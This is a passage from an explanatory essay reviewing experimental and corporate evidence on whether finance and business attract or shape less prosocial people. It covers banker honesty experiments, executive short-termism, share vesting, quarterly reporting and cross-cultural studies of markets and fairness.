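In a separate experiment, 515 students in Cologne and Düsseldorf were put in groups of three. Each received 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared fund. Each token contributed paid 0.6 tokens to every group member, so it cost the giver 0.4 tokens and gave the other two a total of 1.2. Students with little interest in finance contributed 10.2 tokens on average, and those with the most interest 7.6. Gill and colleagues do not know what jobs these students later took, but the result makes it less likely that the pattern in Frankfurt was a local accident.

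People also select themselves into government work. Gill and colleagues cite a study in India, by Hanna and Wang, in which students who cheated in a laboratory task were keener to work in the public sector. Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark. Applicants to the German police were more trustworthy than high school students of about the same age, according to Friebel and colleagues. The effect of moving decisions from banks to ministries might therefore vary by country, with more considerate people making them in Denmark and less considerate people in India.

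### Reminding bankers of their jobs

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested how banking affects people who already work in it. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. Half worked in the bank's core business, such as trading or asset management, and the rest in support units. The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer either seven questions about their work or questions about other matters, such as how much television they watched.

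Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand which side would win, and each winning toss could earn them about $20. They were paid only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but an honest group should report wins about half the time.

The bankers who were asked about television reported wins 51.6 percent of the time, which is consistent with honesty. Those who were asked about their work reported wins 58.2 percent of the time. If they lied only for money, they misreported about 16 percent of their losing tosses. A similar reminder of their work had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries. Questions about banking also had no significant effect on 222 students, so merely thinking about banks and money does not seem to make people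 lie.

This experiment cannot show whether dishonest people choose banking. Even if banking attracted only liars, random assignment would put liars in both groups, and both would report too many wins. Apart from chance, only the reminder can make the groups differ. However, the group without a reminder reported honestly, which is some evidence that dishonest people do not choose banking.

The experiment only partly tests whether working in a bank changes people. After more than a decade in banking, these employees were still honest when they were not thinking about work. If the bank had changed them, it had changed how they behaved at work without making them dishonest in general. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, points out that their behaviour could also be what their profession requires, and that the experiment cannot cleanly separate this from a bad business culture.

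Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with commercial bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East and found that the reminder had no significant effect (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, 2019).

| Bankers | Wins reported without the reminder | Wins reported with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues, 128 people | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Asia-Pacific, 620 people | 53.0% | 54.0% |
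| Middle East, 148 people | 54.9% | 56.9% |

The original difference of 6.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true effect in that bank could have been close to zero. Chance could also explain the gap between that result and the one in the Asia-Pacific region. In an average of the three samples that gives more weight to the larger ones, the reminder raises reported wins by about 2 points, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to about 4. The effect is probably small in most banks, if it exists.

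However, the bank in the original experiment may have been unusual. Ritter (2019) reports in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* that it had been involved in several legal disputes over its business practices. By the time of the second experiment, banks knew about the first one and had reason to fear embarrassment. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Both teams think banks with a sound culture were more likely to agree. The banks that refused could therefore have a harmful culture.

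Rahwan and colleagues also compared bankers who had received no reminder with people in other jobs. In Cohn and colleagues' data, the bankers were more honest than the others. In the Asia-Pacific samples, bankers reported winning 53.0 percent of the time and others 54.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The Asia-Pacific bankers also did not report significantly fewer wins when the money would go to charity, which suggests that their lying had little to do with greed.

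These findings and the selection that Gill and colleagues found can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Keeping most of the money in a trust game is ungenerous but doesn't involve lying, so a banker might return very little to a partner and still report his coin tosses truthfully.

### Chief executives of coffee mills

In 2001 Ernst Fehr and John List had 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills play a trust game, most of them at their industry's annual conference. They wanted to check whether chief executives are particularly selfish, which would make experiments with students a poor guide to business (Fehr and List 2004, *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*). For comparison, 126 students at the University of Costa Rica played the same game.

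The rules were similar to those in Frankfurt, but both players started with 10 units, each worth $2 to the chief executives and 20 cents to the students. The chief executives sent 5.9 units on average, and the students sent 4.0. The chief executives also returned 44 percent of the tripled sum, compared with 32 percent for the students. The first player breaks even if he gets back a third of that sum, so trusting a chief executive was usually profitable and less risky than trusting a student.

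In a second version, the first player could name the sum he wanted back and threaten to fine the other player 4 units for returning less. Sixty-one percent of the chief executives made this threat, compared with 79 percent of the students. Players who were threatened usually returned less. Chief executives returned 33 percent of the tripled sum when threatened, and 61 percent when their partner could have threatened them but chose not to. First players who made no threat had also sent more money, but the difference remained after Fehr and List allowed for this.

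The fine was too small to make a selfish person comply. Chief executives who threatened it asked for about 13 units back on average, so the partner did better by paying the 4-unit fine and keeping the rest. Similarly, a law that fined the chemical firm $1 million for burying sludge that costs $10 million to treat would not deter an indifferent owner, and it might annoy one who had been willing to treat the waste anyway.

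This experiment is weak evidence against the idea that people at the top are unusually selfish. The chief executives were older, richer and more often male than the students, and Fehr and List had no matched group of people in ordinary jobs. The money may also have meant less to the chief executives, even though they were paid at ten times the students' rate. The students earned an average of $5.65 in about an hour, when a good job would have paid them about $2. The chief executives knew that their anonymous partners came from their own industry, and they may have treated a fellow mill owner better than they would treat a stranger.

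The chief executives may also have learned from running coffee mills that trust is good for business. In that case, they might have been no more trustworthy when young than the students were, and the work would have made them more so, as Montesquieu expected of commerce.

### From the lecture hall to the top

Converting the main results into standard deviations allows a rough comparison between stages of a career, although the experiments measured different kinds of conduct.

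| Stage | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a field | Economics students and other students in Zurich | Economists about 0.2 less generous |
| Getting a first job | Finance and other industries in Frankfurt | Finance about 0.5 less trustworthy |
| Learning the norms | Bankers with and without a reminder, three samples | About 0.1 less honest with the reminder |
| Reaching the top | Chief executives and students in Costa Rica | Chief executives about 0.5 more trustworthy |

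There is reasonable evidence of selection for low prosociality when people choose a field and take their first job. The evidence that employers select for it is weaker, since they seem to let less trustworthy applicants through without clearly preferring them. The results on bankers concern how people are shaped rather than how they are selected. The studies here don't support selection into top positions, and Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable students gained no more power than others over about 14 years.

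When less trustworthy graduates go into finance, other industries get the more trustworthy ones, so this sorting alone would do little to make the chief executives later drawn from all these graduates less trustworthy. The 221 graduates in Frankfurt returned 20.0 percent on average, and sorting them into industries does not change that figure. Suppose that finance, which hired a third of them, eventually supplied half of all chief executives, and that trustworthiness did not otherwise affect promotion. The future chief executives would then have returned 18.8 percent on average, only about 0.08 standard deviations less than the whole group.

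Sorting could matter more if financiers have unusual power over the future. A bank can make proper waste treatment a condition of lending to a chemical firm, and one banker may make such decisions for dozens of firms. Even a modest difference in the banker's character could then affect many towns, if his superiors and competitors leave him any choice.

All these games involve living people. In the trust game, the second player responds to someone who has just taken a risk for her. People not yet born can't take that risk, so someone who repays kindness generously might still do nothing for them.

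Generosity to living people and concern for future generations probably go together to some extent, as they did in Law and colleagues' survey and in the games in Dhaka. If trustworthiness correlated at 0.2 with concern for future generations, the graduates who went into finance would be about 0.1 standard deviations less concerned than the others. Researchers could replace this guess with a measurement by having students play a game like Hauser and colleagues' before their first job and again after ten years at work.

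## Company evidence on pay, time horizons and dismissals

Company records show what executives do when their own pay and jobs are at stake, rather than a few euros. They suggest that executives cut worthwhile spending when they stand to gain from a higher share price today, although economists disagree about how much harm this does. The same executive behaves differently as his incentives change, so most of this evidence points to constraints on executives rather than selection of less caring people. A leader's character may also matter, but there is little evidence that boards routinely remove leaders who care about the future.

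### Why a far-sighted manager might cut investment

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the stock market can make managers short-sighted when investors cannot observe some kinds of spending, even if investors know that managers cut it to raise the share price. Many economists had dismissed this worry because they thought investors would recognise a harmful cut and mark the shares down, so a manager who wanted a high share price would not make it.

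Investors can easily see a new factory, but they cannot tell extra spending on looking after customers from a rise in ordinary running costs. A manager can therefore raise this year's earnings by cutting this spending, which lowers next year's earnings. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year's earnings at an unfavorable interest rate.

Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year, and take every extra dollar of earnings this year as a sign that the company will earn 20 cents more in each later year. An unexpected dollar then adds $2 to the value of the company (0.20/0.10), and a manager who is about to sell some of his shares gains from that. In Stein's model, he goes on borrowing until the last dollar he borrows will cost the company this many dollars next year:

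(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

Here *r* is the return that investors require, *π* is the fraction of his shares that the manager sells at today's price, and *α* is the 20 cents. If he sells none, the formula gives $1.10, so he makes every investment that returns more than 10 percent. If he sells 5 percent, it gives $1.27, so he turns down hidden investments that return less than 27 percent. If the chemical firm can treat a batch of sludge for $1 million now or clean up a spill for $1.2 million next year, treatment returns 20 percent. That is good for the shareholders, but a manager who sells 5 percent of his shares will put it off.

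Investors expect managers to do this, so they mark down reported earnings. A manager who stopped would only hurt himself, because investors would mark down his honest figures too. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Shareholders would do better if no manager inflated earnings, but if investors trusted the figures, every manager would gain by inflating his own.

The manager in this model need not be callous. He cares about later earnings, and the model requires only that he also care about the current share price, perhaps because he fears a takeover at a low price or the company needs to issue new shares. A kinder replacement would change little unless she cared less about the share price.

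### What executives admit

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 American executives in 2005. According to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, 78 percent would give up at least a small amount of long-term value to smooth their companies' earnings. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, reports that almost half would rather reject a worthwhile project than miss stock analysts' profit forecasts.

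Few people like to admit that they serve their shareholders badly, so the true percentages may be higher. On the other hand, a small sacrifice might be sensible if steady earnings reassure lenders. The LessWrong post *Short Termism* also objects that a company which hits its target through creative accounting is gaming a measure, not trading future profits for present ones. This is a fair point about accounting tricks, but a company that rejects a good project does give up future profits.

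### When an executive's shares are about to vest

Companies often pay executives in shares that vest, or become free to sell, only after several years. Executives usually sell some of the shares when they vest. The board typically set the vesting date years earlier, so it should have little to do with how good the company's current projects are.

In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen used these dates to test Stein's idea on American companies, quarter by quarter. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more of their shares, and their companies' investment grew more slowly. The yearly slowdown equalled 0.2 percent of the company's assets, or 11 percent of the average company's investment. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and chief executives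 tended to sell shares just after it came out.

There are at least two innocent explanations, but the evidence counts against both. Chief executives may usually waste money on pet projects and stop when they are thinking about the share price, but Edmans and colleagues found no other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower costs relative to sales. Boards may arrange for shares to vest when they expect few good projects, but the result held when the researchers counted only shares granted at least two years before, and few boards can foresee a bad quarter that far ahead. The researchers could not observe whether the abandoned projects would have paid off.

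Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, avoided this problem by studying takeovers and buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares). Investors can later see whether these were good purchases. Both were slightly more common when the chief executive had more shares vesting. The table shows how much the annual return on a company's shares changed when vesting was one standard deviation higher.

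| Period | Buybacks | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The two quarters around the event | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| Third year | | −0.73% |
| Fourth year | | −0.62% |

In one of their examples, the software company Bazaarvoice bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million worth. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal, and the shares later fell below $7. Internal messages showed that executives had wanted to eliminate their main competitor, so they probably knew a lawsuit was likely.

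These studies are some of the best evidence for constraint in business, because a chief executive does not become less empathetic each time his shares vest. A more scrupulous executive might respond less to vesting, but Edmans and colleagues compared quarters and did not test for differences in personality. The effects are also modest, and most corporate investment does not depend on when shares vest.

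### What happens to executives who miss the forecast

Suspiciously many American companies report profits that exactly match or barely exceed analysts' forecasts, and few fall just short. Terry compared these two groups. Spending on research and development grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it, and over the next four years their number of new patents grew 23 percent less. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. This pattern fits deliberate cuts, because spending a dollar less on research immediately adds a dollar to profits, while accountants spread the cost of buildings and equipment over many years.

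Chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies just met the forecast earned 3.6 percent more than those whose companies just missed it. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, compared with an average departure rate of 12.3 percent. Terry warns that these gaps are not the effects of meeting a target, because companies that are doing better can reach it more easily.

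Even if missing the forecast caused the whole gap in departures, those departures would select only weakly for executives with little concern for future generations. Suppose that half of all executives have little such concern, and that in close cases they meet the forecast 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. After ten such years, their share of the remaining executives would have risen from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

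Boards could protect executives from this pressure, but Terry argues that they don't because it makes their companies more valuable. In his model, managers enjoy the prestige of large research budgets and would otherwise spend too much, so a penalty for missing targets raises the value of the average company by about 1 percent. But research also benefits other companies and their customers. Terry estimates that the lost research slows American economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers people's welfare by about 1 percent.

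If that loss of growth continued for a century, incomes would be about 5 percent lower than otherwise. Here the owners gain from a practice that makes later people poorer, much as critics of capitalism suspect, but no one involved needs to have unusually little empathy. The estimate depends heavily on the model, and not all research benefits later generations.

### Listed and private companies

If the stock market causes the problem, private companies should invest more than listed ones. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested substantially more relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news,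 as Stein's model implies.

Matching cannot remove all the other differences between private and listed companies, though. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard (2016) avoided some of them by studying American natural gas producers, whose wells are much alike. When the price of gas changed, listed producers adjusted their drilling more than private ones. Gilje and Taillard attribute this to the listed producers' easier access to money. Listing therefore seems to bring both pressure to show profits and the means to invest, and which matters more may depend on the industry.

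### The case that companies are not short-sighted

The law article *Stock Market Short-Termism* quotes a report in The Economist that many people in American boardrooms believe a dangerous short-termism has taken hold. The economist Steven Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, replies that critics have complained about this since around 1980. If companies had neglected their future for that long, their profits should have collapsed by now. Instead, American corporate profits have been high as a share of the economy. Share prices have also been high relative to current profits, which makes sense only if investors expect large profits later.

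Investors also fund companies that make no profits. Venture capitalists have done so for decades, and Stein mentions the biotechnology company Genentech, which had a high share price while losing money. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even impatient traders may support long-term projects, because they can sell at a profit as soon as other investors learn about a project, without waiting for it to pay off.

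Stein's model allows for such companies. Investors learn very little from the current earnings of a company whose main product does not exist yet. If an extra dollar of earnings this year leads investors to expect only 2 cents more in later years, instead of 20, the manager in the earlier example rejects hidden investments that return less than 17 percent, instead of 27 percent. One money manager told Stein that analysts of young technology companies joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Aghion and Stein (2008) add that investors sometimes shift their attention from profit margins to growth. A company may then lose money for years while still trying to impress investors with this quarter's sales.

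Stein also argues that managers may be investing too little even though share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. The economist Michael Jensen took these rises to mean that managers have no reason to underinvest. But if managers accept only projects that return more than 27 percent, each accepted project is very good news for investors. A stronger reaction from investors may therefore mean that managers are rejecting more good projects.

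The evidence on innovation is mixed and does not suggest general harm. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu (2017) found that in industries that depend on outside funding, listed companies spent more on research than similar private ones and had better patents. Shai Bernstein (2015) found that after companies listed, the quality of their own inventions declined, partly because inventors left, but they bought more inventions from others. Alon Brav and colleagues (2018) found that companies targeted by activist hedge funds cut their research budgets but then produced more patents, and more frequently cited ones.

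Kaplan makes a strong case against the claim that American business is ruining itself. High profits could partly reflect weak competition or low interest rates, but if companies had sacrificed their own future for forty years, the damage would probably be visible by now. Profits don't measure harm to later generations, though. A company can raise its profits for sixty years by burying its waste, and if other people then pay for the damage, its accounts may never show it.

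### The discount rates companies use

Companies usually compare a project's return with a "hurdle rate", the lowest return they will accept. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented* cites a 1995 survey by James Poterba and Lawrence Summers in which companies set this rate higher than their cost of capital, which is what they pay lenders and shareholders for money. The average hurdle rate was 12.2 percent a year above inflation. At that rate, $100 million of damage in sixty years counts as about $100,000 today, compared with $5.4 million at 5 percent.

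*Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), by Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber, uses the discount rates that executives mention in conference calls with investors. When a company's cost of capital changes, its discount rate moves in the same direction but by much less. The gap therefore widened as the cost of capital fell over the first two decades of this century, and companies turned down projects that would have earned more than they cost to fund.

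Gormsen and Huber's results weaken the defence of markets that rests on patient savers. In Becker's model, the most patient households bring the interest rate down to their own discount rate, but the results suggest that much of this patience is not reflected in the hurdle rates managers use to choose projects. Unless the law requires waste treatment, a kind plant manager who must apply head office's hurdle rate will reject it as readily as an unkind one.

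### Quarterly reports

Some people blame short-termism on the rule that American public companies must report their results every quarter. The SEC introduced the rule in 1970, after 15 years of requiring only half-yearly reports. President Trump recommended ending the requirement in September 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*), and on May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting each company choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. SEC Chair Atkins presented the change mainly as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*).

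The SEC's semi-annual reporting plan was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) described a group of professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. A campaign page, Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), reports that the SEC received more than 200,000 comments and that 99 percent opposed the change. People who join a letter-writing campaign are not a random sample, but the opponents include investors with long horizons. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include public and union pension funds, also opposes the plan in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026).

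The SEC itself considers less frequent reports unlikely to affect projects meant to make a profit in five or ten years, and suggests that executives' pay may matter more. It calls the research on quarterly reports and short-termism mixed. One European study found more short-termism where companies had to report more often, while a British one found that compulsory quarterly reports had practically no effect on investment. The change may still be worthwhile because a company that switched would save an estimated $198,000 a year in direct costs.

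### Narrow votes on long-term pay

In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal tested the effects of tying executives' pay to long-term results, using American shareholders' votes on proposals to do so. A company where such a proposal wins 51 percent of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49 percent, so comparing the two is almost like running an experiment that assigns long-term pay at random.

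Companies where the proposal narrowly passed later invested more in innovation and in relations with employees, communities and the environment. Their value and operating performance also improved. Edmans and colleagues cite this result alongside their own as evidence that pay affects what executives do.

The votes changed executives' incentives without first selecting kinder executives, so this result too supports the constraint account. It is also hopeful for later generations, at least where protecting them is profitable within the period the new contracts cover. But long-term pay turned out to be profitable, so these companies made no sacrifice for anyone. The comparison is less informative about companies where almost none or almost all of the shareholders would support such a proposal.

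### Whether it matters who is in charge

How a company behaves seems to depend partly on who runs it, not only on pay and competition. In *Managing with Style*, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003) followed several hundred senior managers who had worked for at least two large American companies. Some managers borrowed more, bought more companies or invested more than others, and they tended to keep these habits when they changed employers.

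But a board that wants to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, in which case the board's plan explains the cuts. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) therefore looked at companies whose chief executives had died, fallen ill or retired at a normal age, since the boards had not timed these departures to bring in a new direction. Company policies shifted no more than usual afterwards. On this evidence, a leader's style matters mostly when the board has selected it, so what boards look for is a greater concern than callous executives themselves.

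Both studies concern ordinary business decisions. Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith (2019) looked at materialism, which is closer to moral character, by identifying chief executives who owned unusually expensive houses, cars and boats. These executives' companies had lower ratings for social responsibility. Again, though, boards that care little about such ratings may prefer materialistic candidates.

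Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu (2017), in *Shaped by Their Daughters*, found that companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1 percent higher on social responsibility than the median company. The difference was largest for diversity but also appeared in ratings for the environment and the treatment of employees. Earlier research suggested that having daughters makes parents care more about other people's welfare. A child's sex is close to random, and boards do not choose it.

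The comparison of leaders with and without daughters is the best evidence here for the fourth link, that leaders' character, as well as their situation, changes what companies do. It is also a case of formation, though by family life rather than business. But the ratings mostly count policies and controversies, and a company can score well without preventing any pollution. Parents with more children are also more likely to have a daughter, so the comparison has to allow for family size. None of these researchers measured empathy.

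### Whether boards remove far-sighted leaders

Venkatesh's story of the caring chief executive who loses her job can be tested against company records. In *Higher Highs and Lower Lows* (2017), Timothy Hubbard, Dane Christensen and Scott Graffin studied dismissals at large American companies. They found that chief executives who had invested more in social responsibility were more likely than others to lose their jobs when financial results were poor, and less likely when results were good.

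Whether this works against responsible leaders overall depends on how often they have bad years. In an invented example, boards dismiss 4 percent of ordinary chief executives after a good year and 10 percent after a bad one, compared with 2 and 16 percent of responsible ones. If three years in four are good, both groups lose 5.5 percent a year, so dismissals favor neither. If only half the years are good, the ordinary group loses 7 percent a year and the responsible group loses 9 percent.

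Venkatesh's prediction therefore seems right for companies that are falling behind their rivals. It would apply to more companies if responsible conduct itself caused the bad years, which is most likely where prices barely cover costs. Ratings of social responsibility also combine costly restraint with charity and good publicity, and directors may react differently to each.

The best-known recent case is that of Emmanuel Faber, who became chief executive of the French food company Danone in 2014. In June 2020, shareholders voted to make Danone an *entreprise à mission*, a company that writes social and environmental goals into its statutes, with 99 percent of votes in favour. In March 2021, the board removed Faber as chairman and chief executive after two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had pressed for a change of leadership.

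Faber might have lost his job even if he had had no interest in the environment, although his admirers saw his dismissal as proof that financial markets do not tolerate leaders like him. Danone's shares had done much worse than those of its rivals Nestlé and Unilever, and the pandemic had hurt its sales of bottled water. Faber had also announced up to 2,000 job cuts, which angered the unions, and newspapers reported that he had fallen out with other directors.

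Danone kept its new legal status after Faber left. If the directors had objected mainly to his goals, they would probably have tried to drop it, although they could have kept the status and pursued the goals less eagerly. The case fits Hubbard and colleagues' finding quite well, since shareholders applauded Faber's ideals until the results disappointed them. One dismissal with this many possible causes cannot show that markets select against concern for the future.

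### Families, foundations and governments

Managers face different pressures depending on who owns the company. Pascual Berrone and colleagues (2010) compared the toxic emissions of 194 listed American companies and found that family-controlled ones polluted less, particularly when their plants were close together. Families may care about their reputation in places where the neighbours know them. This legacy motive probably protects people downstream less well when nobody can trace the pollution to its source.

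Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) found that from 2007 to 2016, independent private companies emitted less greenhouse gas than comparable listed ones and were less likely to be penalized by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies owned by investment funds did no better than listed ones. All three groups seek profit in the same markets, so private ownership alone cannot explain the difference. Pressure from outside investors might explain it, and so might the kind of person who chooses to keep a company independent.

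In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that such companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. A foundation has no heirs to spend the fortune and is hard to take over, so foundation control removes some of the pressure in Stein's model. But this research does not show whether people living near the companies' factories are better off.

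In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) found that government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, which have no shareholders to please, broke environmental laws more often than private ones. Regulators were also less likely to punish the government-owned facilities. A town that pays for a cleaner power plant must raise taxes or electricity prices, and its officials answer to present-day voters.

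Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos (2023) found the opposite among listed companies in many countries. Companies with the state as a major owner did more about environmental issues. Their measure relies largely on ratings, while Konisky and Teodoro counted violations of the law. The state-controlled companies also had private shareholders, unlike a town's water utility. State ownership can evidently go with either good or bad conduct, so removing the profit motive is not enough to protect future generations.

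### Ten years and sixty years

Nearly all of this research defines "long-term" as between two and ten years and measures success by the company's own value. The buried drums leak after sixty years, so a chief executive with a ten-year contract, patient shareholders and no quarterly reports would still have no financial reason to treat the waste unless buyers, courts or regulators made the company pay sooner.

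A longer horizon can even be worse for future generations. An oil company that plans for forty years will invest in fields that one with a shorter horizon would leave undeveloped. If the company drills fewer wells because its chief executive's shares are about to vest, then by Edmans and colleagues' method the cut is a sign of short-termism. Shareholders may well lose from the cut, but people living in 2100 might gain.

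## Comparisons between societies and economic systems

Comparisons between societies give little support to the fifth link, the claim that all this happens more in profit-driven economies than under other systems. People who do more buying and selling usually treat strangers slightly better, and the planned economies of the twentieth century left later generations some of the worst pollution in Europe. But almost all of this research concerns ordinary citizens or national policies, so it provides very little evidence about the people at the top.

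### Sharing with strangers in fifteen societies

For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a large team ran economic games in 15 communities, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in rural Missouri. In one game, a player divided about a day's wages with an anonymous member of their community, who had no say in the split. The team measured market exposure as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

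Players with more market exposure shared more evenly. Henrich's team estimates that people who buy all their food and follow a world religion such as Islam or Christianity offer about 23 percentage points more than people who buy none and have a local religion. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a 2013 review, reports that two such projects covered 24 societies, and that differences in income, wealth and education did not explain the pattern. Henrich's team thinks markets make people fairer, because those who often trade with strangers get into the habit of treating them fairly, even when nobody can punish them for being unfair.

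Hunter-gatherers often keep more in such games than Americans or Europeans do, yet they are well known for sharing food, so a low offer does not prove that people are selfish in daily life. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) describes a version of the game in which Hadza players could take as well as give. Of those who started with more food, 40.9 percent shared it, while 58.8 percent of those who started with less took some from their partner. Equality among the Hadza seems to depend a good deal on people demanding their share.

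People not yet born cannot ask for anything, so a custom of giving to whoever asks protects them no better than competition does. A habit of giving to anonymous strangers might protect them better. However, Hadza people with more exposure to markets and farming were slightly more willing to accept unequal outcomes.

The games are also unreliable. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* reports that the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon, gave away 5.9 percent on average, while an earlier study found 32 percent. The two studies used different stakes, and players in the earlier one had played other games in the same session. But the 26-point gap between the studies is larger than the combined difference that Henrich's team associated with markets and religion.

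### Folklore and trade routes

Fifteen communities is a small sample, and fair-mindedness may attract trade rather than result from it. In *Market exposure and human morality*, the economist Benjamin Enke (2023) addressed both problems using folklore from 943 pre-industrial societies. He scored each society's market exposure by how many of 30 concepts, such as "trade", "money" and "profit", appear in its stories. He scored its morals similarly. For example, a society ranks high on moral universalism if its stories mention justice and fairness often compared with family, homeland and obedience.

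Societies one standard deviation higher on the market score were 0.29 standard deviations higher on prosocial behaviour, 0.41 on trust, 0.40 on universalism and 0.44 on guilt, shame and anger. The pattern also held between neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Societies with more stories about schools and teachers, by contrast, were lower on universalism, so Enke was probably not just measuring modernisation.

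Enke used geography to argue that markets cause the difference. People who live where forest meets grassland have more to exchange with their neighbours than people surrounded by forest, and people whose land later lay near a trade route had more opportunity to trade. Neither group is likely to have settled there because it valued fairness. When Enke used only the differences in market exposure that these two geographic features predict, the link with universalism grew to between 1.3 and 1.8 standard deviations. The link with trust became too uncertain to rule out chance when he compared societies within the same modern country.

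An estimate that more than triples is partly a reason for caution. Traders carried religions, including Islam, along their routes, and a new religion can change a people's stories independently of buying and selling. Enke acknowledges that his method fails if trade routes affected morals in ways other than through markets. He also points out that counting words ignores their context. For example, a tale in which a merchant robs a widow who trusted him would raise a society's scores for both markets and trust.

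### Cattle markets that began as army camps

Rustagi's *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (2024) makes the strongest case that markets improve conduct and comes closest to addressing concern for the future. Rustagi studied Arsi Oromo herders in the mountains of southern Ethiopia, who had no trading towns before 1900. The emperor Menelik conquered the area and built army camps on ground that was easy to defend. After he died in 1913, the camps lost their military purpose and became marketplaces. The Arsi had settled in clan territories long before and rarely moved, so chance largely determined which of them ended up near a market.

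Rustagi compared people from the same clan who use the same market but live one to five hours' walk from it. He had 720 of them play a game in which two strangers could each pay into a shared fund, and measured how closely each player would match the other's contribution. A score of 1 means a player gives more whenever the partner does, and 0 usually means the player gives nothing. He also asked how long people spent guarding their group's forest, and whether the group banned grazing there for part of the year, which lets young trees grow.

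| Measure | Average | Change for each extra 1.1 hours' walk |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a partner's contribution | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Guarding the forest | 27.8 hours a month | −6 hours |
| Ban on grazing in the forest | 1.5 months a year | −0.8 months |

The first of these differences is about a third of a standard deviation. Groups near a market may need more guards because stolen wood is easier to sell there, but this would not explain how people played the game.

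Rustagi's explanation is that herders cannot easily tell a healthy cow from a sick one. Far from the market, they trade with people they know, who would lose their reputation by cheating. Near the market, they buy from strangers, so everyone gains if people learn to be honest without being watched. To check this, he examined markets for goods that buyers can easily inspect and found that living near one made no difference to people's conduct.

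The need to trust strangers probably made these herders more cooperative, whereas profit did not. Nobody can trade with people who will live a century from now, so traders don't need to earn their trust. Those people benefit only if habits learned with living strangers carry over to them. The longer grazing bans suggest that such habits sometimes do, although the bans also benefit the herders and their own children, who will use the forest too.

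### Studies that find harm or no effect

Other field studies are less consistent. In *Does market participation promote generalized trust?*, Siziba and Bulte (2012) found that market integration seemed to lower trust in the short term in experiments from Zimbabwe and Mozambique, though not in every country. UC Santa Barbara's *Share and Share Alike* reports no sign that markets reduced sharing or increased inequality among the Tsimane'. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* lists several studies in which people with more market exposure were more generous, but calls the support from one of them weak.

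Markets may change whom people treat well more than how well they behave overall. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) quotes a study of 543 people in 13 Greenland villages who could gain by breaking a rule. Villagers who took part in the market economy behaved better towards anonymous others, while the rest were more considerate to people from their own village. If villagers see the next generation as neighbours, those outside the market economy may treat that generation better. This would fit the restraint of the Bangladeshi villagers who chose on behalf of later groups.

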